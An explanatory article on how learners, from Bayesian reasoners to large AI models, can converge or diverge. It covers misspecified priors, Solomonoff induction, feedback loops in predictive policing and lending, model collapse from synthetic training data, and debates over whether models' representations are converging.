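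Suppose a student gives two unrelated political claims a probability of 50% each and treats them as independent, so the chance that they are both true or both false is also 50%. But the student knows that people who take up politics usually end up 90% sure that each claim is true or 90% sure that each is false. Even if such people still treat the claims as independent, they give an 82% chance (0.9² + 0.1²) to the claims being both true or both false. A student who expects to become like them breaks Bayes' rule by staying at 50%, because the rule requires a figure close to 82% now. Danenberg cites a 2023 paper in which Dorst argues that such predictable divergence can still be rational, but defending it requires going beyond the standard Bayesian model.

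### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

So far, at least one of the learners' hypotheses has been true. Suppose instead that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads 80% of the time. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood ratio favours the fair coin by about 4,700 to 1. With more tosses, the learner becomes practically certain that the coin is fair and keeps forecasting 50% heads, even though about 60% of the tosses it sees are heads.

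In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved in general that, as data accumulate, such a misspecified learner's probability concentrates on the hypotheses nearest the truth among those it has. The distance is Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)), the measure Fehlauer and colleagues used to compare language models, where P is the true probability and Q is the hypothesis's. Using natural logarithms, the distance for the coin with 60% heads is 0.020 to the fair coin and 0.105 to the coin with 80% heads.

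Learners with different hypotheses can therefore see the same data and settle on different false conclusions. If a second learner considers only the values 30% and 70%, the same tosses make it practically certain of 70%. The two learners will then disagree for ever about both the coin and the next toss.

When several hypotheses are equally near the truth, a learner may never settle on one, as Acemoglu and colleagues note about Berk's theorem. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. Its odds for 60% are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. A lead of 30 heads is ordinary after 1,000 tosses, and gives odds of about 190,000 to 1 for the 60% coin. Sooner or later tails will lead by as much, and the learner will become just as sure of the 40% coin. Its belief will keep switching between the two for ever.

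### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner could try to avoid misspecification by considering every hypothesis that fits the data, but it would still need a way to choose among them. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented colour word, "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that any emerald nobody examines before 2100 is blue.

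Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose people grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is the same as "grue" with green and blue exchanged. They would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" is the word that mentions a date. Until 2100 the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is 1, so if a learner expects green emeralds after that, it does so because of its inductive bias.

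We can count the possibilities in a smaller case adapted from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021). A bowl of oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has tried five kinds and wants to predict the other three. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of results for those three, all consistent with the five known results.

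Whatever the learner predicts, exactly one of the eight completions makes all three predictions correct. Three completions make two of them correct, three make one correct, and one makes none correct. The average is

(1 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 1.5

or half of the three predictions. This is true whether the learner follows the pattern in the first five bowls, predicts the opposite of the pattern, or always says "tasty".

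The American computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general version, the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. It also covers cases in which a kind of bowl is only sometimes tasty. If we average equally over all possible relations between inputs and labels, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 50% on inputs outside its training data. Developers often choose between models by cross-validation, which means testing them on examples held back from training and choosing the best. By Wolpert's reasoning, choosing the worst is equally justified.

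Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute this conclusion because giving every possible relation the same weight is itself a strong assumption. It makes the known bowls uninformative about the unknown ones, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that no method for predicting from data alone can succeed in every situation, so each such method has an inductive bias.

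They also point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that the user chooses. We can then judge the algorithm by how well it uses that model. Suppose the user's model contains only rules in which a single feature decides whether oatmeal is tasty. There are six such rules, since each of the three features could work in either direction. Any two of them disagree about at least four of the eight kinds of bowl, so any five kinds are enough to single out one rule. If one of the six rules is true, an algorithm that picks the rule with the fewest errors on the five known bowls will predict the other three correctly, while one that picks the rule with the most errors will not.

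This justifies the algorithm relative to the model, but the model may still be wrong. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses that no model has an absolute justification, since every set of hypotheses, even a set of simple ones, does badly in some situations. Two learners that choose different models can both use their data as well as possible and still disagree about the remaining bowls.

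### The search for a universal prior

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer could produce. Imagine a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, and feed it a program written by tossing a fair coin for each binary digit. Solomonoff's probability for a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

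M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and counts only as many digits of each program as the machine needs to produce x. A 10-digit program adds about one thousandth to the sum and a 20-digit program about one millionth, so strings with short programs get high probabilities. To predict the next digit, the learner compares the probability of x followed by 0 with that of x followed by 1.

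We can also describe such a learner as a weighted average of many predictors, and Sterkenburg gives a guarantee for such averages. A forecast's surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that came next. If a predictor has weight w, the average's total surprise exceeds that predictor's total by at most −log₂ w, however long the sequence. For a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits. So if any predictor in the pool does well, the average soon does nearly as well.

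However, nobody can carry out Solomonoff's method, because it learns every string that follows an exact rule a computer can carry out, and by Putnam's argument no computer program can do that. We can only approximate it by running more programs for longer, which raises our estimate of M(x) towards the true value. But a forecast is a ratio of two such estimates, and the ratio can move up or down, so we never know how close it is to the true value. Any fixed procedure for stopping the calculation and making a forecast is an ordinary program, so Putnam's argument applies to it too. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

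The choice of universal machine creates another problem. A string may have a short program on one machine and a long one on another. Any universal machine can imitate any other, so their probabilities can differ by at most a constant factor:

c × M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C × M_U(x)

Here U and V are the two machines, and c and C are fixed numbers that don't depend on the string. If V needs a program of 100 binary digits to imitate U, its probability for a string can be lower than U's by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Enough evidence can outweigh this difference, but with only a few observations, the choice of machine can determine the learner's answer. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, it typically takes about 840 tosses to shift the odds by that factor towards the 70% hypothesis and away from a fair coin.

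Researchers disagree about how much the choice of universal machine matters. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that the field usually treats the choice as largely insignificant because the theorems hold for every universal machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the choice matters little if everyone agrees on one suitable reference machine. But that agreement would be a shared assumption that did not come from the data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that the literature describes the method as highly dependent on the machine. It cites a 2015 result by Leike and Hutter that any way of acting, in any environment, counts as optimal on some machine.

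Sterkenburg explains how both sides can cite a theorem. For any two fixed machines, the difference between them per digit becomes negligible as the sequence grows, but for a fixed sequence, we can choose machines that make the ratio between their probabilities anything we like. This is a new form of Goodman's puzzle, because one machine may have a short program for "green" and another a short program for "grue". For any two learners of Solomonoff's type, there are also sequences on which their forecasts never converge with each other. Such sequences are exceptional, because if the data come from a process that a computer could simulate, both learners' forecasts approach the true probabilities with probability 1.

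Some advocates also see Solomonoff's prior as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations. Sterkenburg is sceptical because the proof that the method succeeds relies only on every computable hypothesis getting some weight. Simple hypotheses don't need to get more, and we can describe the same priors without mentioning short programs.

*Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) starts from a learner with a prior that a computer can calculate, and examines exactly which sequences make its forecasts merge with those of similar learners. This is a more modest approach than looking for one prior that suits everyone. The older theorems establish only that merging happens with probability 1, without identifying the exceptions.

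Their answer uses a standard definition of randomness. A sequence is random for a given prior if it passes every test, from a broad class that computers can carry out, for patterns that are extremely improbable under that prior. For a fair coin, a sequence with 60% heads in the long run fails, and so does one that alternates between heads and tails. Huttegger and colleagues compare the first prior with every other computable prior for which the expected total difference between the two priors' next-step forecasts is finite. They prove that a sequence is random for the first prior exactly when the total difference along that sequence is finite for each of these other priors, which means that the forecasts converge on every random sequence.

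As in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, learner A's uniform prior is close enough to C's strong prior for a fair coin, but not to D's certainty that the coin is fair. Huttegger and colleagues describe the condition as requiring learners to share some basic assumptions about the process they observe. They say their kind of merging is more limited than Solomonoff's, and they don't claim that any prior is universal.

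## What happens when a system's conclusions shape the data it sees next?

When a learner's conclusions determine what it observes next, a little early bad luck can leave it permanently with a wrong answer, even if it reasons correctly throughout. The learner that stopped betting on a coin after three heads in ten tosses is one example. Real systems have the same problem when a bank lends only to people its model predicts will repay, or when developers train a language model on text that earlier models wrote.

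### An urn that settles on an accident

The simplest model of path dependence is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), the share of red balls settles down with probability 1, but the value it settles on is random and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One run may settle at 12% red and another at 83%.

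Early draws matter most. The first draw moves the share of red from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the first ball is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority.

After h red balls in n draws, the share of red in the urn is (h + 1) / (n + 2). A learner with a uniform prior makes the same estimate of a coin's chance of heads after h heads in n tosses. An observer who saw only the results could not distinguish the draws from tosses of a coin whose chance of heads was picked at random beforehand. But the coin's bias is set before the first toss and the urn's final share of red is not, so an observer of the urn would become ever more confident of a number that the urn's own draws had produced.

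### Giving up too soon

A learner that chooses between two options can get stuck in a similar way. It knows that the safe option pays half the time, but it doesn't know that the other pays 70% of the time. It starts with a uniform prior for the unknown option and takes that option as long as it estimates the chance of a payout to be at least 0.5. By the coin learner's formula, the estimate drops below 0.5 as soon as failures outnumber successes. The learner then switches to the safe option and never goes back, because it sees no more results that could raise its estimate of the other one.

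To find the probability q that this ever happens, consider the first try. It fails with probability 0.3, and the learner gives up at once. If it succeeds, failures have to catch up by one and then gain one more, which has probability q × q. So

q = 0.3 + 0.7q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 3/7. The right one is 3/7, about 43%, because the unknown option usually succeeds, so some learners never give up on it. Most of those who give up do so early, with 30% of all learners stopping after one try and another 6% after three. The remaining 57% keep taking the unknown option, and their estimates approach 0.7. If two identical learners face this choice separately, there is a 49% chance that they end with opposite policies.

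Only underestimates of the unknown option last, because they lead the learner to stop trying it. If the option produced a reward 30% of the time, a learner that expected more would keep trying it and discover the true rate.

The learner in this example considers only the next payment. A more patient one would accept a probable loss now to gain information it could use later. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied whether the best possible policy avoids the problem. He considered a seller who can choose among a few prices and doesn't know how well the product will sell at each. The seller maximizes expected profit over an endless future, counting later profits for less than earlier ones. Rothschild showed that even this seller may end up charging the wrong price forever.

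The two options show why. Suppose a payment in the next round is worth 90% as much as a payment now, and the unknown option fails twice at the start. The learner now estimates its chance of paying at 0.25, so a third try costs 0.25 of a payment on average compared with the safe option. At best, that try would reveal the unknown option's exact chance of paying. There is only a one in eight chance that it is better than the safe option, and the average gain from knowing would be 1/64 of a payment per round. All future rounds together are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9 rounds now, so the information is worth at most 9/64, or about 0.14, of a payment. This is less than the 0.25 that the third try costs, so the learner is right to give up.

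If an option pays 70% of the time, 9% of learners will see it fail on their first two tries. If the next payment is worth 99% as much as one now, then by the same calculation a learner gives up after at most four straight failures at the start, which happens to 0.8% of learners. More patient learners abandon a good option less often, but some risk remains as long as they value future payments less than present ones.

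### The price of exploration

A learner can avoid getting stuck if it keeps trying the unknown option occasionally, whatever its current estimate. If it does so in a random 5% of rounds, its estimate approaches 0.7 with probability 1. But if the option is bad and pays only 30% of the time, each try loses 0.2 of a payment on average, so the learner loses an average of 0.01 of a payment per round forever.

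The learner could instead explore less and less often, for example with probability 1/n in round n. It never stops exploring, so its estimate still converges, and the average loss per round from exploring approaches zero. But it explores only about 7 times in the first thousand rounds and 14 times in the first million, so if it starts out wrong, it may stay wrong for a very long time.

A variant of Pólya's urn has the same weakness. Whenever someone draws a ball, they add several balls of its colour and a few of the other colour. Pemantle reports that the share of red then always approaches one half, even if they add 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. Early accidents eventually stop mattering, but this can take a long time. When they add 1,000 balls and one, the number of draws must grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰ to halve an early lead. When they add nine and one,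 it must grow by a factor of 32.

Exploring can also harm other people. To find out whether its model is too pessimistic, a bank has to lend to some applicants it expects to default, and a parole board has to release some prisoners it expects to reoffend. A learner therefore needs to choose its experiments carefully as well as run enough of them.

### Patrols that find what they look for

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers, and what the officers find goes back into the records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in areas A and B respectively. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn decides which area the only officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into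 the urn.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the system behaves like Pólya's urn, except that nothing changes on days when officers find no crime. It settles on a random division of patrols and never learns that the areas are alike. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, B's share of patrols approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues aim for patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B about 52%.

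That result describes the limit, which may be very far off. If each area starts with one record and we ignore luck, it takes more than 30 billion recorded crimes before B has 90% of them. With rates this close, early luck would matter more than the drift toward B over any realistic period. The drift is faster if the rates differ more. It is also faster if the system discards old records, because recent crimes then make up more of the total.

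The researchers also simulated patrols in Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use from public health data. In the two areas with the most records, they estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols. In the simulation, each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 days, the system moved towards sending every patrol to the first area.

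Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where officers patrol, so these reports provide some of the data that exploration would. When reports and officers' discoveries counted equally, the division of patrols was still wrong but much closer to the correct one. The paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols.

They also propose a simple correction: discard more records from the areas that officers visit more. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system discards 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, A and B then contribute the same number of records, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. They tested this on PredPol, a commercial program, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the correction, its predictions varied widely between runs and did not approach the right division, whereas with the correction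 they fluctuated around it.

All this evidence comes from simulations in which officers find crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and warn that their correction might then fail. The correction removes the effect of where officers go, but if officers overlook more crime in one area than in another, the records will still be wrong, like those of the coin learners with the faulty camera.

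### Predictions that change the outcome

The urn model treats crime rates as fixed, but patrols may also deter crime. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. In its main example, a bank that considers a customer risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default.

Suppose that the default rate in some group of customers is 5% plus half of whatever rate the bank predicted. A bank that predicts 20% sees 15% of the group default. It retrains its model and predicts 15%, then sees 12.5%, and so on. Another bank starts with a prediction of 2% and sees 6%, then 8%, then 9%. Both banks approach 10%, where the prediction matches the outcome, so the starting point stops mattering even though the predictions change the data.

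Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. In the bank's method of scoring errors, γ measures how sharply the error rises on either side of its minimum, and β measures how fast its slope can change as the model or the data change. For a single predicted number and squared errors, γ/β is 1, and in the example ε is 0.5. The theorem assumes exact retraining on unlimited data, but the researchers prove a similar result for large samples. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if ε reaches the limit.

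With a stronger response, the default rate might be 1.2 times the prediction minus 2 percentage points, but never below 1% or above 40%. A bank that starts by predicting 12% sees 12.4%, then 12.9%, and ends at 40%. A bank that starts at 8% sees 7.6%, then 7.1%, and ends at 1%. Both banks have the same kind of customers and use the same method, and each bank's records confirm its own prediction.

So both predictions are accurate, but one group of customers defaults 40 times as often as the other. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

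Sometimes retraining never settles on a stable prediction. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be jammed, drivers may avoid it and leave it empty. After retraining on this data, the app predicts a clear road, so drivers return and jam it again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version in which the prediction switches between 0 and 1 forever.

A stable model may not have the smallest possible error. In the example where both banks' predictions approached 10%, predicting 10% gives an average squared error of 0.09 per customer (counting a default as 1 and a repaid loan as 0). If a bank instead predicted that nobody would default, 5% would, and the error would be 0.05. The prediction would be false, but it would lead to cheaper loans, which would reduce defaults and make customers' behaviour easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the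 stable model and the one with the smallest error are close together when predictions affect the data only weakly.

### Models trained on model output

Text that language models write ends up on the web, where developers collect training data for later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, rare content disappears first, and the output of later models may bear little resemblance to the original data. They call this process model collapse.

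The simplest case is a system that only counts how often each phrase occurs in 1,000 examples, draws 1,000 new examples at random using those frequencies, and repeats the process on the new set. A phrase that makes up one example in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the next set, and once it is gone it can't come back. The frequencies of common phrases also drift by chance, until only one phrase is left. A phrase's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so if 70% of the examples use one word and 30% use a synonym, the synonym takes over in 30% of runs.

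Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, trained the next generation on the results, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text less well. They more often wrote text that the original model was likely to produce, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. For example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

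When each generation of models also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. But these models went through their training data ten times instead of five, so the original articles may not explain the whole difference.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that collapse is avoidable if synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data instead of replacing them. Pólya's urn shows why. Suppose a model starts with 1,000 human examples, 700 with one word and 300 with its synonym, and adds its own output one example at a time, each drawn from everything collected so far. The first word's share typically settles within about 1.5 percentage points of 70%, even though the ratio of synthetic to human examples grows without limit. If each generation instead replaces all the data with 1,000 new examples, one word disappears after about 1,200 generations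 on average.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they mean different things by "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any rise in error. Others, who used the word only for errors that grow without limit, said the same graph showed no collapse.

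Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on deleting all earlier data, which developers don't do. They don't expect a catastrophic loss of performance in large models trained on accumulating data, but they do expect these models to lose some rare content, with much of the harm falling on smaller groups of people. They say nobody knows how much will be lost or how quickly. In a case they consider more realistic, developers keep all the data but train on only a sample of it. The error seemed to level off in experiments on this case, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

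Reviews from 2026 are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call recovery from collapse nearly impossible, but they list keeping enough real data as one remedy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in an idealized case where synthetic data replaces all the real data, and reports that even 1% real data changes the outcome.

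The choice of comparison explains some of this disagreement. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies the term "collapse" when a model does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, synthetic text could improve a model and still count as causing collapse if the same amount of human text would have improved it much more.

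Larger-scale experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no decline in performance when language models were trained on a mixture of natural text and text rephrased by a model. Textbook-style synthetic text did produce patterns like those of collapse. But the experiments covered only one round of training, so they don't show whether small errors would build up over many generations.

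*Technohybridism* (2026) emphasizes that people also select which outputs to publish and keep. They bring in outside evidence when they check facts and discard false statements, much as residents' reports do for the police, but selecting for popularity could speed up the loss of rare content.

Repeated training does not always degrade the data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* found that, in a simplified mathematical model of neural networks, successive generations can settle on a stable, well-structured set of data. That data may still be false, and the result may not carry over to more realistic networks.

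Most of these studies follow a single line of models, each trained on its predecessor's output. A model trained on web text is more likely to learn from the output of many models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of this kind of training.

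## Are large AI models becoming more alike, and does that bring them closer to the truth?

As large AI models improve, they increasingly agree on which inputs resemble each other. They agree much less on how similar those inputs are, and models with similar internals can still give different answers. Growing agreement doesn't show that models are approaching the truth, because models that share training text or design can share mistakes.

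### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

When a neural network processes a picture or a sentence, it turns the input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that the representations of different networks are converging, even when one network has learned only from pictures and another only from text. They proposed that the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside, and the training data correspond to those shadows.

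We can't compare two representations number by number, because networks use lists of different lengths and the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs are close together. For each input, they find the k nearest other inputs in each network and count how many appear in both sets:

score = average over all inputs of (shared neighbours / k)

Suppose a vision model and a language model each encode five things as a single number. The vision model gets photographs, and the language model gets captions. With k = 2, the comparison looks like this:

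| | Vision model | Two nearest | Language model | Two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | dog, wolf | 2 | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| Dog | 2 | cat, wolf | 0 | cat, car | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | 4 | dog, cat | 9 | bus, car | 0 of 2 |
| Car | 10 | bus, wolf | 5 | bus, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Bus | 13 | car, wolf | 6 | car, wolf | 2 of 2 |

The score is 5/10, or 0.5. Chance would also give 0.5, because each input's two nearest neighbours come from only four candidates. With k = 1, the models' nearest neighbours differ only for the wolf, so the score is 0.8, while chance would give 0.25. In general, two unrelated models compared on n inputs score k/(n − 1) on average.

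Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs and k = 10. Models that did well on more of the 19 test tasks had more similar neighbours. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. More detailed captions also improved the match.

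The highest score between vision and language models was 0.16, so fewer than two in ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01 for a single comparison, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a major difference between the models.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of this convergence. The first is that networks now do many tasks, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. For example, further tasks might have ruled out some of the conflicting rules that the 100 copies of BERT learned. The second is that a larger network is more likely to be able to produce the best representation, if there is one. The third is that networks have a bias towards simple solutions, which is stronger in larger networks. This bias would stop large networks from using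 their extra capacity to fit the same data in different, complicated ways.

To show what the networks might be converging on, Huh and colleagues describe an idealized world. It consists of separate events, and every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. In this world, a certain kind of network learns to measure the similarity of two events a and b by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

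similarity = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 4%, and both in 2%. If dogs and leashes were unrelated, both would appear in 0.4% of scenes, so they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. Pictures and descriptions match events one to one, so this ratio is the same in both. With enough data, a network trained only on pictures and a network trained only on descriptions therefore learn the same similarities, up to a constant.

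The proof doesn't hold if pictures or descriptions lose information. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech. The proof also assumes that events appear in the data as often as they happen. Web text doesn't meet this condition, since plane crashes get far more coverage than safe landings. Two networks trained on such text could converge on the same similarities, but these would reflect how often events are reported rather than how often they happen.

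Huh and colleagues conclude that if models are converging on reality, larger ones should make fewer false statements, provided that their training data are diverse and lose little information. They expect bias to remain, with larger models reproducing the biases in their data more faithfully instead of exaggerating them.

### How much of the similarity is chance?

Some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the width and depth of the networks.

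Width is the number of numbers in a representation. It matters for global measures, which use the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two networks produce nothing but random numbers, with d numbers for each of n inputs. Any position in one network's list will correlate slightly with any position in the other's by luck, and the square of this correlation averages about 1/(n − 1). There are d × d pairs of positions, and squares can't cancel out, so the total is about d²/(n − 1). CKA then divides by a measure of how strongly each network's numbers vary together. For random numbers, the result is roughly

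chance score = d / (n + d)

Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures and models whose widths ranged from about a fifth of that number to eight times it. Two random networks would score 0.16 at the narrow end and 0.89 at the wide end by this formula. Gröger and colleagues show that width also inflates scores when the models do have something in common, though the size of the effect differs because real representations are not random. The neighbour score barely has this problem, because its chance level of k/(n − 1) does not depend on width.

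Deeper models have more chances to reach a high similarity score by luck, because a network produces a new representation at each layer. Researchers don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Suppose each pair has a 5% chance of reaching some high score by luck. With two layers each, two models have four pairs, and the chance that at least one reaches that score is 19%. With ten layers each, they have 100 pairs, and the chance is over 99%. Layers of the same model resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller than in this example.

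To measure what luck alone can produce, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that the picture of a cat might go with the caption for a bus. They then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the original score:

calibrated score = (original score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the original score is below τ

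If the original score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, for instance, the calibrated score is 0.2. A perfect match still scores 1.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, including the model families Huh and colleagues had used. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability was 0.86. Calibration reduced it to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Other global measures also lost their trend, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The results were similar for models that process video.

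Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement of items. They also found no convergence in the distances between neighbours. They call their view the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. It refines the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis more than it refutes it, since models that matched in their whole arrangement would also match in their neighbours. Failing to find global convergence after calibration also does not prove that there is none.

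*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, all the inputs are joined into a single network of links with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree. The measure is the number of links that the two models' trees share.

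In the example with five inputs, the vision model's tree links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to car, and car to bus. The language model's tree links dog to cat, cat to car, car to bus, and bus to wolf. The two trees share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5. Two unrelated trees with n inputs share 2/n of their links on average, which is 0.4 here and about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, the tree is not a fully separate test of large-scale structure, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may be one reason the tree and neighbour scores rank the model pairs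 almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

You et al. then gave less weight to shared links whose relative lengths differed between the models. At the most tolerant setting, a link whose length differed by 10% kept 91% of its weight, and the models kept about 85% of their original score. At a setting ten times as strict, such a link kept 39% of its weight, and the models kept 35% to 39% of their score. The scores also rose less with model size as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. This is stronger evidence than the drop in scores, which any stricter rule would cause. The models therefore converge much less on exact distances than on which things are related.

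### Similar representations and different answers

Networks are somewhat similar before they learn anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Untrained versions with random weights had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864, while the trained models had 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and training makes them less alike, contrary to the Platonic hypothesis.

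The CKA figures are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang did not subtract a shuffled baseline. With 800 problems and 2,000 numbers per representation, pure noise would score about 0.71. They also compared each problem's five nearest neighbours across models and found an overlap of 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. Chance would give less than 0.01, so the size of the representations can't explain this overlap. A likely reason is that even an untrained network gives the same word the same numbers whenever it occurs, so texts that share words can end up close together. Shared words can't explain the agreement between pictures and captions, which have no words or pixels in common.

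The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved, with a CKA of 0.897 against 0.830. The neighbour score showed the same pattern, and so did CKA in models with 70 billion weights or more. If representations became similar because they represented reality accurately, we would expect the models to be more alike on the problems that most of them solved.

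Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy school problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, while a science question may allow several methods. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs separate testing.

The models' internal representations also became much less similar as they moved from reading a problem to answering it. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer whose internal numbers could be used to predict, better than chance, whether its answer would be right. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. Pairs of models that gave different answers even had slightly more similar representations in their middle layers than pairs that gave the same answer. So how similarly two models encode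 a question is a poor guide to whether they will agree on the answer.

### What similar structure leaves open

Even a perfect match between models' representations would not show that they are accurate. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that different networks share some structure. They point out that saying this structure is growing is a further claim, and saying it describes the world correctly is another, so each of the three claims needs its own evidence.

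Networks can match even when what they represent does not exist, as the word "dragon" illustrates. In a network trained on English, its representation lies near those of "serpent" and "monster". The Portuguese word for dragon has equivalent neighbours in a network trained on Portuguese, and pictures of dragons have similar ones. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that dragon stories are real even if dragons are not. But then the networks are converging on what people write and draw, which includes their fictions and could also include their errors.

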